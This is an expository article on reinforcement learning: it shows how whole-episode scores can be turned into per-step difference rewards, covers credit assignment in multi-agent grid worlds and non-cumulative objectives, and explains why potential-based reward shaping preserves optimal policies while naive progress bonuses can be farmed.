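# Turning Whole-Episode Scores into Single-Step Rewards, and the Cost of Undiscounted Sums

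## Episodes, scores and learners that need a reward at every step

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error rather than being shown the right action. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. The standard algorithms take in one such number, called a reward, after every action. Many tasks give only a single score at the end, such as a win or loss in checkers or the total haul of samples from a team of exploring robots. A designer can still run the standard algorithms on such a task by setting the reward to zero at every step but the last, which is valid but makes learning slow. The alternative is to break the score into informative rewards along the way, which is difficult to do without changing which behaviour scores best.

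### Basic terms

At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a single-step reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Most of the theory assumes the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

An episode is one complete run of the task. It ends after a fixed number of steps T or when the agent reaches a terminal state, and then the task resets. The episodic utility U is a number that scores a complete episode by what the designer wants; it is written G when it scores a whole team. The learner receives a reward r at each step, and r may not agree with U unless the designer ensures that it does.

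A learner tries to make its return large. The return from step t, written Z_t, is the sum of the single-step rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

Z_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … + γ^{T−t} r_T

Many textbooks write this quantity as G_t, which is unrelated to the team score G. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward 19 steps away counts for about 13.5% of its original value, and at γ = 1 the sum is undiscounted. In tasks that never end, discounting keeps the sum finite. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, point out that episodes of fixed length do not need discounting, and define the utility of an episode as the undiscounted sum of its rewards.

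Returns vary from one episode to the next, so the theory works with averages. The value function V(s) is the average return of an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy π. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the average return of an agent that takes action a in state s first and follows π afterwards. Their difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the advantage of an action a as the benefit of picking a once and then returning to the policy π, compared with following π all along. If a policy chooses with equal odds between two actions worth 10 and 4, the state is worth 7 and the advantages are +3 and −3. Advantages always average to zero under the policy, so they show which action in a state is better than usual but not whether the state is good.

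### How learners use rewards

A Monte Carlo learner plays an episode to the end, computes the return that followed each action, and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the average of the returns that have followed a in s. It learns only after the episode ends, and it doesn't use other estimates to update this one.

One-step learners update after every action. The best known is Q-learning, whose rule is

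Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The first two terms in the brackets form a target: the reward just received, plus the learner's own current guess about everything after it. Suppose Q(s, a) stands at 2, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimate of 5, γ is 1 and α is 0.1. The target is 6, the gap is 4, and the estimate rises to 2.4. Building one estimate on another in this way is bootstrapping. Sarsa, a close relative, replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action that the agent really takes next, so it learns the value of the policy it is following, exploratory moves included, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy.

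Policy-gradient learners skip the table of estimates as a way of choosing actions. They adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly, for instance the weights of a neural network. After an episode, each action a_t leads to the change

θ ← θ + α (Z_t − b(s_t)) ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. A return above the baseline b(s_t) moves the parameters in that direction, and a return below it moves them the opposite way. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. Its contributions then average to zero, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so it changes the noise in the update but not the expected update. The usual choice is an estimate of V(s_t), which makes Z_t − b(s_t) a noisy sample of the advantage. Current practice still builds on policy gradients, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning*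 (Bista, 2026) teaches them first to readers who are mainly interested in reasoning models.

### Why a final score reaches early actions slowly

In a ten-step corridor, for example, an agent always walks the same way and receives its only reward, U, at the end. With γ = 1, α = 0.5 and every estimate starting at zero, a Q-learner's first episode changes only the last action's estimate, which rises to 0.5U. The earlier actions' estimates stay at zero because each of those updates uses a reward of zero and a next-step estimate of zero. In the second episode, the ninth action's estimate rises to 0.25U, half of the tenth action's estimate after the first episode. The first action's estimate stays at zero for nine episodes, becomes about 0.001U in the tenth, and reaches 0.5U in the nineteenth.

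The corridor is an easy case because nothing in it varies between episodes. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves a much worse result for the delayed-reward processes it analyses, where the number of updates one-step learners need to correct the bias in their estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay.

Monte Carlo learners avoid this problem because the return from the first step already includes the final score, but that return is noisy. Suppose that each of 20 steps succeeds or fails and that the score U counts the successes. The first step offers two actions, one with a 3/4 chance of success and one with a 1/4 chance, and the other 19 steps are coin flips whatever the agent does. The two actions differ by half a point on average, but the score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. For the difference to equal two standard errors, the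 learner must try each action about 158 times. If it could observe the outcome of the first step separately, it would need only six tries of each.

A policy-gradient learner that uses full returns has the same noise. In this example, a baseline subtracts the ten points that the agent expected anyway but doesn't remove the noise from the 19 coin flips. Also, with γ = 1 and no reward before the end, every step of an episode has the same return, U. The blunders in a won game therefore get the same return as the winning move, and the learner can only separate them by comparing many games.

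Which learner suits a task therefore depends on how soon rewards follow the actions that earn them. Agogino and Tumer observe that Monte Carlo estimation works best when later rewards depend heavily on the current action, and that Q-learning often learns faster when an action affects its immediate reward much more than later ones. A designer who can place rewards closer to the actions that earn them moves a task towards the case that favours Q-learning.

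### Which step, and which agent

The credit assignment problem is to determine which action earned a result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who raised it in 1961, and defines it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The survey adds that the field still has no settled mathematical definition of "credit". Researchers usually use action values in its place.

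Their simplest illustration is a small task in which the agent chooses between two actions in every state, but only the first choice affects whether the task ends with a reward of 1 or 0. A learner that credits each action with the final score will also credit the later actions, which have no effect. Advantages correct this if the value estimates are accurate. If the agent makes the first choice with even odds, the starting state has a value of 0.5 and the two opening actions have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. After that, each state's value is exactly the reward the agent will get, so every later advantage is zero. However, a learner with a delayed score doesn't have accurate values at the start.

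This is the problem of *temporal* credit assignment, or determining which steps mattered. Agogino and Tumer give the example of checkers, where the winner may not know which of many moves helped and which did harm. Teams raise the separate problem of *structural* credit assignment, or determining whose actions mattered. In robot soccer, the whole side wins or loses, and a learning algorithm has to judge what one player contributed. Agogino and Tumer use "structural" for credit among agents, which is the sense that matters for teams. Pignatelli and colleagues reserve the term for credit to the individual parameters of a neural network and list credit among agents as a separate problem.

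Working out which step of an episode mattered is similar to working out which member of a team mattered, although the two problems are usually studied separately. Agogino and Tumer recast a single agent's episode as a team problem by assigning a small decision-maker, which they call a node, to each state. Every node picks one action before the episode starts, and the agent follows the choices of the nodes it passes through. To find which step mattered, one can then look for the node that mattered. With m agents on a grid of n squares, the same construction gives nm nodes. The problem is still hard when several agents act over several steps, because an agent's reward at one moment can depend on what a different agent did earlier, and removing one agent changes the rewards of the others in ways that depend on the system.

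### The token grid world

In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino (2002) built a task that has both problems. It is an idealised version of rovers collecting rock samples on Mars with limited power. The conference paper *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, 2002) also studies multiple agents in a grid world.

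The rules are short:

- Agents move on a square grid. At each step, each agent goes one square up, down, left or right.
- A square holds at most one token, with a value between 0 and 1. The first agent to enter the square collects the token, and later visitors find nothing.
- After a fixed number of steps the episode ends. The agents go back to their starting squares and all the tokens return.
- The team's score G is the total value of the tokens collected during the episode.

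Tumer and Agogino write the score as a formula over visits. Let L(x, y) be the number of times that any agent enters square (x, y) during the episode, and Θ(x, y) the value of the token that starts there. Then

G = Σ Θ(x, y) · min(1, L(x, y))

with the sum taken over all squares. The minimum is what makes each token pay once: a second visit raises L from 1 to 2 and leaves G where it was. The order of the visits does not enter into the formula, nor does the identity of the visitor.

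The smaller of the two main set-ups has 40 agents sharing a 20-by-20 grid for 20 steps; the larger has 100 agents sharing a 32-by-32 grid for 32 steps. Even in the smaller one, a single agent has 4²⁰ possible sequences of moves, about 1.1 trillion, so it cannot learn by trying whole sequences and comparing their scores, and has to learn step by step. Each agent observes only its own coordinates. Whether the next square still has its token depends on where all the agents have been, which the coordinates do not show, so the Markov property fails for the agent's observations.

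Tumer and Agogino use a miniature version for analysis, with two agents in a world of six squares. Each agent makes two moves, left or right. One token is worth 10 and another 5. Agent 2 can take the larger token on its first move, and agent 1 can reach the same square on its second. If both go there, L is 2 for that square, the token counts once, and G is 10. If agent 2 goes the other way and collects the smaller token, agent 1 still gets the larger one and G is 15.

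This example already raises both credit questions. In the better outcome, agent 1's first move collects nothing but is needed to reach a token worth 10, so a reward based only on the current square undervalues the move. In the worse outcome, agent 2 collects a token worth 10 that agent 1 would have collected one step later. Rewarding each agent for what it collected gives agent 2 full credit for the token, even though agent 2 added nothing to the team's total.

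G avoids the second mistake because it scores the team as a whole, but it is defined only for a finished episode. Tumer and Agogino call utilities of this kind "problematic to work with directly". Their experiments use Q-learners, which need a reward after each move, so Tumer and Agogino derive single-step rewards whose undiscounted sum equals the episode's score.

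## Rewriting a whole-episode score as a sum of single-step gains

A designer can turn a final score into step rewards by scoring the episode again after every step and giving the learner the change. Let U_t be the prefix utility, which is the score of the first t steps taken on their own. U_0 is then the score before anything has happened, and U_T is the score of the complete episode. If the steps run from 0 to T − 1, the reward for step t is

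r_t = U_{t+1} − U_t

The rewards of a whole episode add up as follows:

r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1} = (U_1 − U_0) + (U_2 − U_1) + … + (U_T − U_{T−1}) = U_T − U_0

The sum telescopes, meaning that each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, leaving U_T − U_0. Starting the sum at a later step t gives the return from that step, Z_t = U_T − U_t. If U_0 does not depend on the agent's actions, the policy that maximizes the average sum of rewards also maximizes the average final score.

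### The step reward in the token grid world

Tumer and Agogino introduced this reward so that Q-learners and Sarsa learners could work on the token grid world. Their formula for the team's score applies just as well to an unfinished episode, so let C(L) stand for the value that it gives to any set of visits L (Tumer and Agogino call this function V). Let L_{<t} be the visits that all agents made before step t, so that L_{<t+1} also includes the visits at step t. The team's reward for step t is

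GR_t = C(L_{<t+1}) − C(L_{<t})

The same difference appears in a replication of the experiment by 't Hoen and Bohte, in *COllective INtelligence with Sequences of Actions*.

Only the first visit to a square changes the score, so GR_t is the total value of the tokens the team picks up at step t. Tumer and colleagues define it this way in the conference paper. If two agents enter an unvisited square at the same step, its token counts once.

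In the six-square world with tokens worth 10 and 5, the worse outcome has prefix scores of 0, 10 and 10, so its step rewards are 10 and 0. In the better outcome, both agents reach their tokens on the second move, so the prefix scores are 0, 0 and 15 and the step rewards are 0 and 15. In each case the rewards add up to the whole-episode score, 10 for the worse outcome and 15 for the better one. With step rewards, a learner doesn't have to wait until the end of the episode for a reward, but it still has to look ahead, because the better plan gives no reward on its first move.

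### What the identity requires

The cancellation is plain arithmetic and holds for any list of numbers. Whether it helps a learner depends on five premises.

Rewriting a whole-episode score as a sum of single-step gains requires a score for every prefix of the episode. The grid-world formula applies to any set of visits, so the first seven steps of a 20-step episode have a token total. A checkers game stopped after seven moves has no winner, so the designer has to choose what an unfinished game is worth. Zero is a legitimate choice, but it brings back the original reward, which gives nothing before the last move. Another choice is the expected result from the current position, if an estimate is available.

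The empty prefix must score the same under every policy. In the grid world its score is always zero. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (Nasrin, 2026) gives a case where it is not zero. The agent edits a persistence diagram, a set of points that records the scales at which features such as loops appear and vanish in a data set. The agent should minimise an objective J, which measures how far the diagram is from what the designer wants. The reward for an edit is J_t − J_{t+1}, so the total is J_0 − J_T, and Nasrin notes that maximising this total minimises the final J whenever J_0 is fixed. If the starting point is random, maximising the average total still minimises the average final J, because the average J_0 does not depend on the policy. But if the agent picks its own starting point, maximising the total may not minimise the final J. Lowering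 J from 100 to 60 would earn the agent 40 and lowering it from 50 to 45 would earn 5, although 45 is the better result.

The last prefix must receive the full utility. If a designer scores checkers positions by the lead in pieces, the rewards add up to the final lead, and the agent learns to finish with more pieces rather than to win. The designer can fix this by replacing the last prefix score with the actual result. If a loss counts as 0, an agent that loses after being four pieces ahead gets a last reward of −4 and a total of 0.

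The learner must maximise the undiscounted sum. With γ below 1, U_1 is added at full weight in the first reward but subtracted at weight γ in the second, so the two terms no longer cancel. In that case, Nasrin suggests giving the reward at the end of the episode instead, or adding a shaping term. The Q-learners in 't Hoen and Bohte's replication used γ = 0.95, so they were not maximising exactly the token total.

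The state must also include what the next gain depends on. The single-step rewards add up to the whole-episode score regardless of what the agent can observe, but the proof that Q-learning converges to the best policy assumes the Markov property, which the agents' coordinates in the grid world don't satisfy. A full state would record which squares are already empty, which on a 20-by-20 grid allows 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, as well as the positions of all 40 agents and the number of steps left. Tumer and Agogino's learners therefore optimise the right total but aren't guaranteed to find its maximum.

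### Scores that are not sums

The token score is a sum over squares, but the identity also holds for scores that are not sums. In network routing, for example, a path is only as fast as its slowest link, so the objective is the minimum of the step values. Suppose an episode has step values 3, 1 and 2. The minimum of an empty list has no natural value, so we set U_0 to 0. The prefix scores are then 0, 3, 1 and 1. The rewards are 3, −2 and 0, which sum to 1, the minimum step value.

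The step value of 1 lowers the agent's score by 2 points here because the minimum so far was 3. If the minimum had already been 1, the same step would have left the score unchanged. The reward thus depends on the running minimum, which may not be clear from the current situation, so the state has to include it.

The same construction works for any score of a finite history. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) use it to examine the hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories, satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), a utility function over histories represents them. The reward for each new transition can then be the change in utility it causes. They call this result trivial because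 the reward may depend on the whole history, so a learner with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

A reward that depends only on the latest transition requires a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting a transition in front of two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor that depends only on that transition. Scoring a history by its minimum violates the axiom. Putting a step worth 1 in front of histories with minima of 3 and 2 lowers both minima to 1, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0. Putting the same step in front of histories with minima of 0.5 and 0 leaves the difference at 0.5. The step would therefore need a factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

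In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) solve the problem by enlarging the state. They consider tasks in which the agent should maximise the expected value of an arbitrary function f of its step values. The reward at each step is the change in f, and the state includes a summary h of the past, which must contain enough information to compute the next change and to update itself. They prove that, for every policy on the enlarged state, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected value of f. Within each episode, the rewards telescope, so their sum is f. Each original episode also corresponds to exactly one episode in the enlarged process, so the probabilities are unchanged.

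The result covers random environments and poor policies as well as optimal ones, and existing guarantees for standard learners carry over. In practice, a layer of code between the environment and an unmodified learner does the conversion. These are some of the objectives that Nägele and colleagues treat, with x for the new step value:

| Objective | What the state carries | Reward |
|---|---|---|
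| Minimum | Running minimum h | min(0, x − h) |
| Maximum | Running maximum h | max(0, x − h) |
| Product | Running product h | xh − h |
| Mean | Sum and number of values | New mean − old mean |
| Sharpe ratio | Mean, mean of squares and number of values | New ratio − old ratio |

For the minimum and the maximum, the first reward is the first value. The Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment performance, is the mean of a portfolio's gains divided by their standard deviation. It is undefined after zero or one gains, because the standard deviation is then zero, so the designer has to set the first two prefix scores by convention. All the summaries in the table stay the same size however long the episode lasts. An arbitrary f may have no such summary, in which case the state has to store every past value.

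A two-step task shows why the summary matters. The objective is the minimum of the two step values. The first step offers no choice and yields 1 or −1 with equal odds. At the second step, the safe action always yields 0, while the risky action yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a 1, the risky action is better because it gives an average minimum of 0.7, against 0 for the safe action. After a −1, the safe action is better because the risky one can only lower the minimum. An agent that remembers the first value and chooses accordingly averages −0.15. The best policy that ignores the first value always takes the risky action and averages −0.2. An earlier method by Wei Cui and Wei Yu, which keeps the original state, always picks the safe action and averages −0.5.

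Nägele and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated lunar lander in gusty wind. The objective was the usual landing reward minus a penalty on the highest speed of the flight. They trained one agent on this objective and a comparison agent with a penalty on the squared speed at every step, which is already a sum and needs no conversion. Both agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. Across a range of penalty weights, the agent with the maximum-speed penalty consistently found better trade-offs between landing reward and top speed.

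In finance, optimising the exact Sharpe ratio improved results in training but not on new data. The agents divided money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500 between 2006 and 2021. They trained on five years of data, and the researchers used the next year to select the best agent and the year after that to test it. The comparison agents maximised the differential Sharpe ratio, an older step-by-step approximation. In training, agents that optimised the exact ratio reached an average Sharpe ratio of 13.33, against 10.51 for the comparison agents. In the test years the averages were 0.51 and 0.53, with no significant difference, because the agents had overfitted to their training years.

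### Changing the update instead of the reward

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the learner's update and leaves the rewards and the state as they are. A standard learner forms its target by adding the reward to its estimate for the remaining steps. For a minimum objective, the target is instead the smaller of the two. With step values 3, 1 and 2, the estimate after learning is 2 before the last step, min(1, 2) = 1 before the second and min(3, 1) = 1 before the first. For a mean, the learner estimates the number of future values and their sum, then divides the sum by the number.

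This avoids enlarging the state, which Tang and colleagues point out can change the optimisation problem the learner faces. In an environment without randomness, an agent that maximises the worst of its future steps also maximises the minimum of the whole episode, whatever came before. This equivalence can fail when the environment is random. In the two-step task, any policy that depends only on the original state can achieve at most −0.2, however its learner updates. Tang and colleagues recognise that the expected value of an aggregate can differ from the aggregate of expected values, and they leave a full treatment of random environments to future work. Their method also excludes objectives such as the median, which has no exact running summary of bounded size. The difference reward can handle a median, but its state must store all past values.

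On the same portfolio task, the new update reached an average test Sharpe ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 for the differential ratio. The standard deviations across the five training runs were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, respectively, so the ranking could easily change with more runs.

### Paying for each improvement to a solution

In combinatorial optimisation, where the task is to find the best of a huge number of arrangements, an unfinished solution often has a natural score. *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (2017) applies Q-learning to problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The agent inserts one city at a time into a partial tour, and its reward is minus the length that the insertion adds. If successive insertions make the tour 8, 11 and 15 units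 long, the rewards are −8, −3 and −4, which add up to −15, minus the length of the finished tour.

Although every insertion has a reward, the 2017 learner uses n-step Q-learning, which collects the rewards of n steps before it updates an estimate. The reason given in the paper is that a one-step update may be too short-sighted when the value of a solution emerges only after many additions. An insertion with a high reward now can lower the rewards of later ones, and its own reward does not include that loss.

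More recent work often reserves step rewards for agents that start with a complete solution and modify it. In *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), agents that build a solution receive a single reward on completion, equal to the objective, while agents that improve a solution receive the immediate gain from each change. According to the paper, the improving agents maximise the total improvement over the episode when the discount factor γ is 1, give less weight to later improvements when it is lower, and count only the next improvement when it is 0.

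Rewarding each improvement can still give the agent the wrong objective. The gains add up to the starting cost minus the final cost, but the user normally wants the best solution found along the way. Suppose the costs in an episode are 10, 12, 7 and 8. The gains are −2, 5 and −1, for a total of 2, although the best solution improved on the start by 3. Nägele and colleagues therefore reward the agent only when it beats its lowest cost so far, and they add the gap between the current cost and that lowest cost to the state. The rewards in this episode become 0, 3 and 0. The agent is no longer penalized for passing through a worse solution on the way to a better one, and it does not have to learn when to stop.

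The researchers compared the two objectives on several problems. In a toy landscape with a peak between the start and the lowest cost, the record-based agent learned much faster. In simplifying ZX-diagrams, which are graphs that represent quantum processes, the ordinary agent needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance. In searches for quantum programs, the researchers divided the record-based agent's average performance over training by the ordinary agent's. This ratio ranged from 1.03 to 1.62 for five tasks that prepared logical quantum states and was within 0.3% of 1 for all five tasks that discovered error-correcting codes. In episodes of many hundreds of steps, the record-based agent was slow to start, perhaps because early attempts mostly raise the cost and so receive no reward.

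These experiments show the value of choosing the right utility more than the value of splitting it into single-step rewards, because both agents in each comparison received rewards at every step instead of only a final score.

### More than one way to score a prefix

One objection to the method is that the decomposition is not unique. The middle scores cancel in the sum, so any choice of them that keeps U_0 and U_T produces rewards with the same total. For the step values 3, 1 and 2, scoring each prefix by its minimum gives the rewards 3, −2 and 0, while scoring every unfinished episode as zero gives 0, 0 and 1. Both sets sum to 1, so the identity is no basis for choosing between them.

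The way prefixes are scored matters little for the choice of policy, because every version ranks complete episodes the same way, but it affects how fast an agent learns. Truncation scores a prefix as if the episode had ended there. This is convenient because it needs no new judgement from the designer, but it is not always informative. In the ten-step corridor from the earlier example, an episode that stops before the end scores zero, so truncation reproduces the delayed reward exactly and the Q-learner is as slow as before.

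Because the rewards are not unique, they also can't be read as a measure of credit. In the worse outcome of the six-square world, the first step earns 10, although agent 2's move added nothing to the team's total. A step's reward measures the change in the score at that moment, not whether the step improved the final result.

### What a Monte Carlo learner gains

Another objection is that the decomposition adds little for a learner that waits for the end of the episode. With the difference rewards, its undiscounted return from step t is U_T − U_t instead of U_T. The prefix score U_t is fixed before the agent acts at step t, so it works as a baseline like the ones that policy-gradient learners already subtract.

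The earlier task, with 20 steps and a score that counts successes, shows that the objection is largely right. For the first action, U_0 is zero, so the return is still the full score and just as noisy as before. Later actions benefit more. The return from the last step now contains only that step's success or failure, so its standard deviation falls from about 2.2 to 0.5. Averaged over all 20 steps, the variance falls by nearly half. However, a learner gains nothing if its baseline already predicts the final score from the successes so far, because that baseline has already removed this noise.

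The change is larger for a Q-learner. In the same task, the target for the first action becomes the outcome of the first step plus an estimate for the other 19. Both opening actions lead to the same next step, so that estimate adds about the same amount to each target, and the difference between the actions appears in the immediate reward. The state can also be smaller. A single reward at the end depends on the number of successes in the whole episode, so the state must include a running count. With the difference rewards, each step's reward depends only on whether that step succeeded, so the state needs only the step number.

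## Adding progress rewards without changing the best policy

The difference rewards described so far replace the final score. Designers often keep a task's existing reward and add bonuses for progress, which researchers call reward shaping. For example, a robot might get a reward for reaching a door and a small bonus for each metre it moves closer. Replacing a score with its increments changes the total only by a constant, but adding bonuses can change it in other ways, so the behaviour that maximises the new total may not be what the designer wanted.

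### Bonuses that an agent can farm

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows how progress rewards can change the best policy, using a row of four squares that leads to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move between squares and earns 100 for moving into the goal, with no discounting. To get the agent to the goal faster, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right between squares. Each of these moves then earns 2 points, while a move back still loses 1, so a round trip between two squares earns 1 point. By repeating the round trip, the agent can collect far more than the goal is worth.

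Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with a Sarsa learner that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the passage Klassen quotes, they say they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because on each lap it earned a reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away. A bonus for staying upright can have the same result if turning towards the goal risks a fall, because the agent may do better by circling and collecting the bonus (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

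In the row of squares, the fix is to subtract 3 points for every step back. A round trip then loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added progress rewards.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general method. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that scores how promising each state is. For every move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

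F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four squares, and 9 for the goal, produce the bonuses and charges of 3 points in Klassen's example.

The proof is a telescoping sum with discounts. Over an episode that visits the states s_0 to s_T, the added rewards come to

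[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^{T−1} Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The potentials in the middle cancel as the prefix scores did, because the factor γ in front of Φ(s′) makes their discounts match. If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s_0), which the agent's actions can't affect. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

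For example, let γ be 0.9 and let an episode pass through states with potentials of 2, 5, 4 and 0. The added rewards are 2.5, −1.4 and −4. After discounting, they are 2.5, −1.26 and −3.24, which add up to −2, the negative of the first potential.

The same argument works from any state, so shaping lowers Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s) under every policy. The advantages stay the same, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) point out, and a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of optimal. The notes credit a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

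The difference rewards are a special case. Suppose a task's only reward is the final score U_T, and γ is 1. Let the potential of an unfinished episode be its prefix utility U_t, and that of a finished episode be zero. Every step before the last then earns U_{t+1} − U_t, and the last step earns U_T − U_{T−1}. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves the undiscounted theorem for tasks of this kind, with the final potential fixed at zero.

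### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes potential shaping as something a designer can add to any reward function, whatever the transition probabilities, without changing the set of optimal policies.

Loops show why, at least without discounting. If the bonuses around every loop sum to zero, the total bonus between two states is the same by every route, so the designer can define Φ(s) as the total from some fixed state to s. Each step's bonus is then a difference of potentials. If the bonuses around some loop sum to a positive number, then in some task the agent can keep repeating the loop to collect them. If the sum is negative, then in some task going round the loop is the best behaviour, but the bonuses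 discourage it.

Potential-based shaping is necessary only if the bonus must preserve the best policy in tasks the designer knows nothing about. A designer who knows the task has more options. For example, doubling every reward never changes the best policy, but the designer has to know the original reward to add a bonus equal to it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

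### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof above assumed that the final state has a potential of zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that without this assumption, shaping can change the best policy, because the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on where the episode ends, which the agent influences. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, it learns to choose the first state, even though that state's original reward is zero.

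Ng and colleagues had dealt with the shaping reward for actions taken *in* a goal state, but these never occur if the episode stops there. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the last step, but this fails too, because the states just before the two goals can differ in potential in the same way. Setting Φ to zero in whatever state the episode ends fixes this. On the last step, the agent then gives back any potential it has built up or recovers any it has lost.

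In an undiscounted task where every episode reaches a goal, the potential at the goals can be any constant, as long as all the goals share it, so the potential of 9 in Klassen's example is harmless. But if a designer uses the lead in pieces as the potential in checkers and keeps it in the final position, the agent is trained to maximise the result plus the final lead.

The same mistake can mislead several learners at once. Grześ describes a two-agent game that can end with a payoff of 10, 9 or −10. Normally, the agents never settle on −10, because the first agent can avoid it by changing its opening move, but a large enough potential on that ending makes it a stable outcome.

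### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. The first starts with some table of estimates Q(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping rewards, but its estimates start higher by Φ(s). The gap between target and estimate is, for the first learner,

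r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and for the second

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so both learners make the same update and their estimates still differ by Φ(s) afterwards. Most rules for choosing actions use only the differences between the estimates in a state, which Φ(s) does not affect, so with these rules the two learners behave identically. Wiewiora suggests that designers of tasks with a finite table of states skip the shaping rewards and put the potential directly into the table.

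When a policy-gradient learner uses full returns, shaping subtracts Φ(s_t) from the return from step t onward, so the potential acts as a baseline.

Initial value estimates can also slow learning. Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, estimates that start below the true values can make the time to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, estimates that start too high keep this growth polynomial, because the agent tries something else whenever an action turns out worse than estimated.

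### Constant shifts of the potential

Even a perfect potential can fail if the learner's initial value estimates don't suit it. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the optimal value function as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, the best actions have a shaped reward of zero and all others have a negative reward, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A Q-learner whose estimates started at 0 converged quickly, although its performance took longer to settle. Learners whose estimates started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. With estimates starting at 1, the agent has to try every action in a state, possibly several times, before it can tell which is best. With estimates starting at −1, it may fixate on a poor action it tried early.

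Choosing the right starting estimates is hard with a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state preserves the preferences between those states. It lowers the shaped reward by (1 − γ)c on an ordinary step and by c on the last step of the episode. While every estimate still equals its starting value Q₀, an update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Müller and Kudenko choose c to cancel both this threshold and the task's usual reward per step, so the first update raises an estimate when F is positive and lowers it when F is negative.

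They tested the method on a grid world with three starting values for the agent's estimates. When the only reward was at the goal, only the shift their formula predicted for each starting value led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. When every step had a reward of −1, some runs with the predicted shift converged very quickly and others did not converge at all. With γ at 0.95 and estimates starting at 0, the formula gives a shift of −20. The agent therefore earned about 20 points for ending an episode wherever it was, and some agents kept returning to a spot where they had once run out of time.

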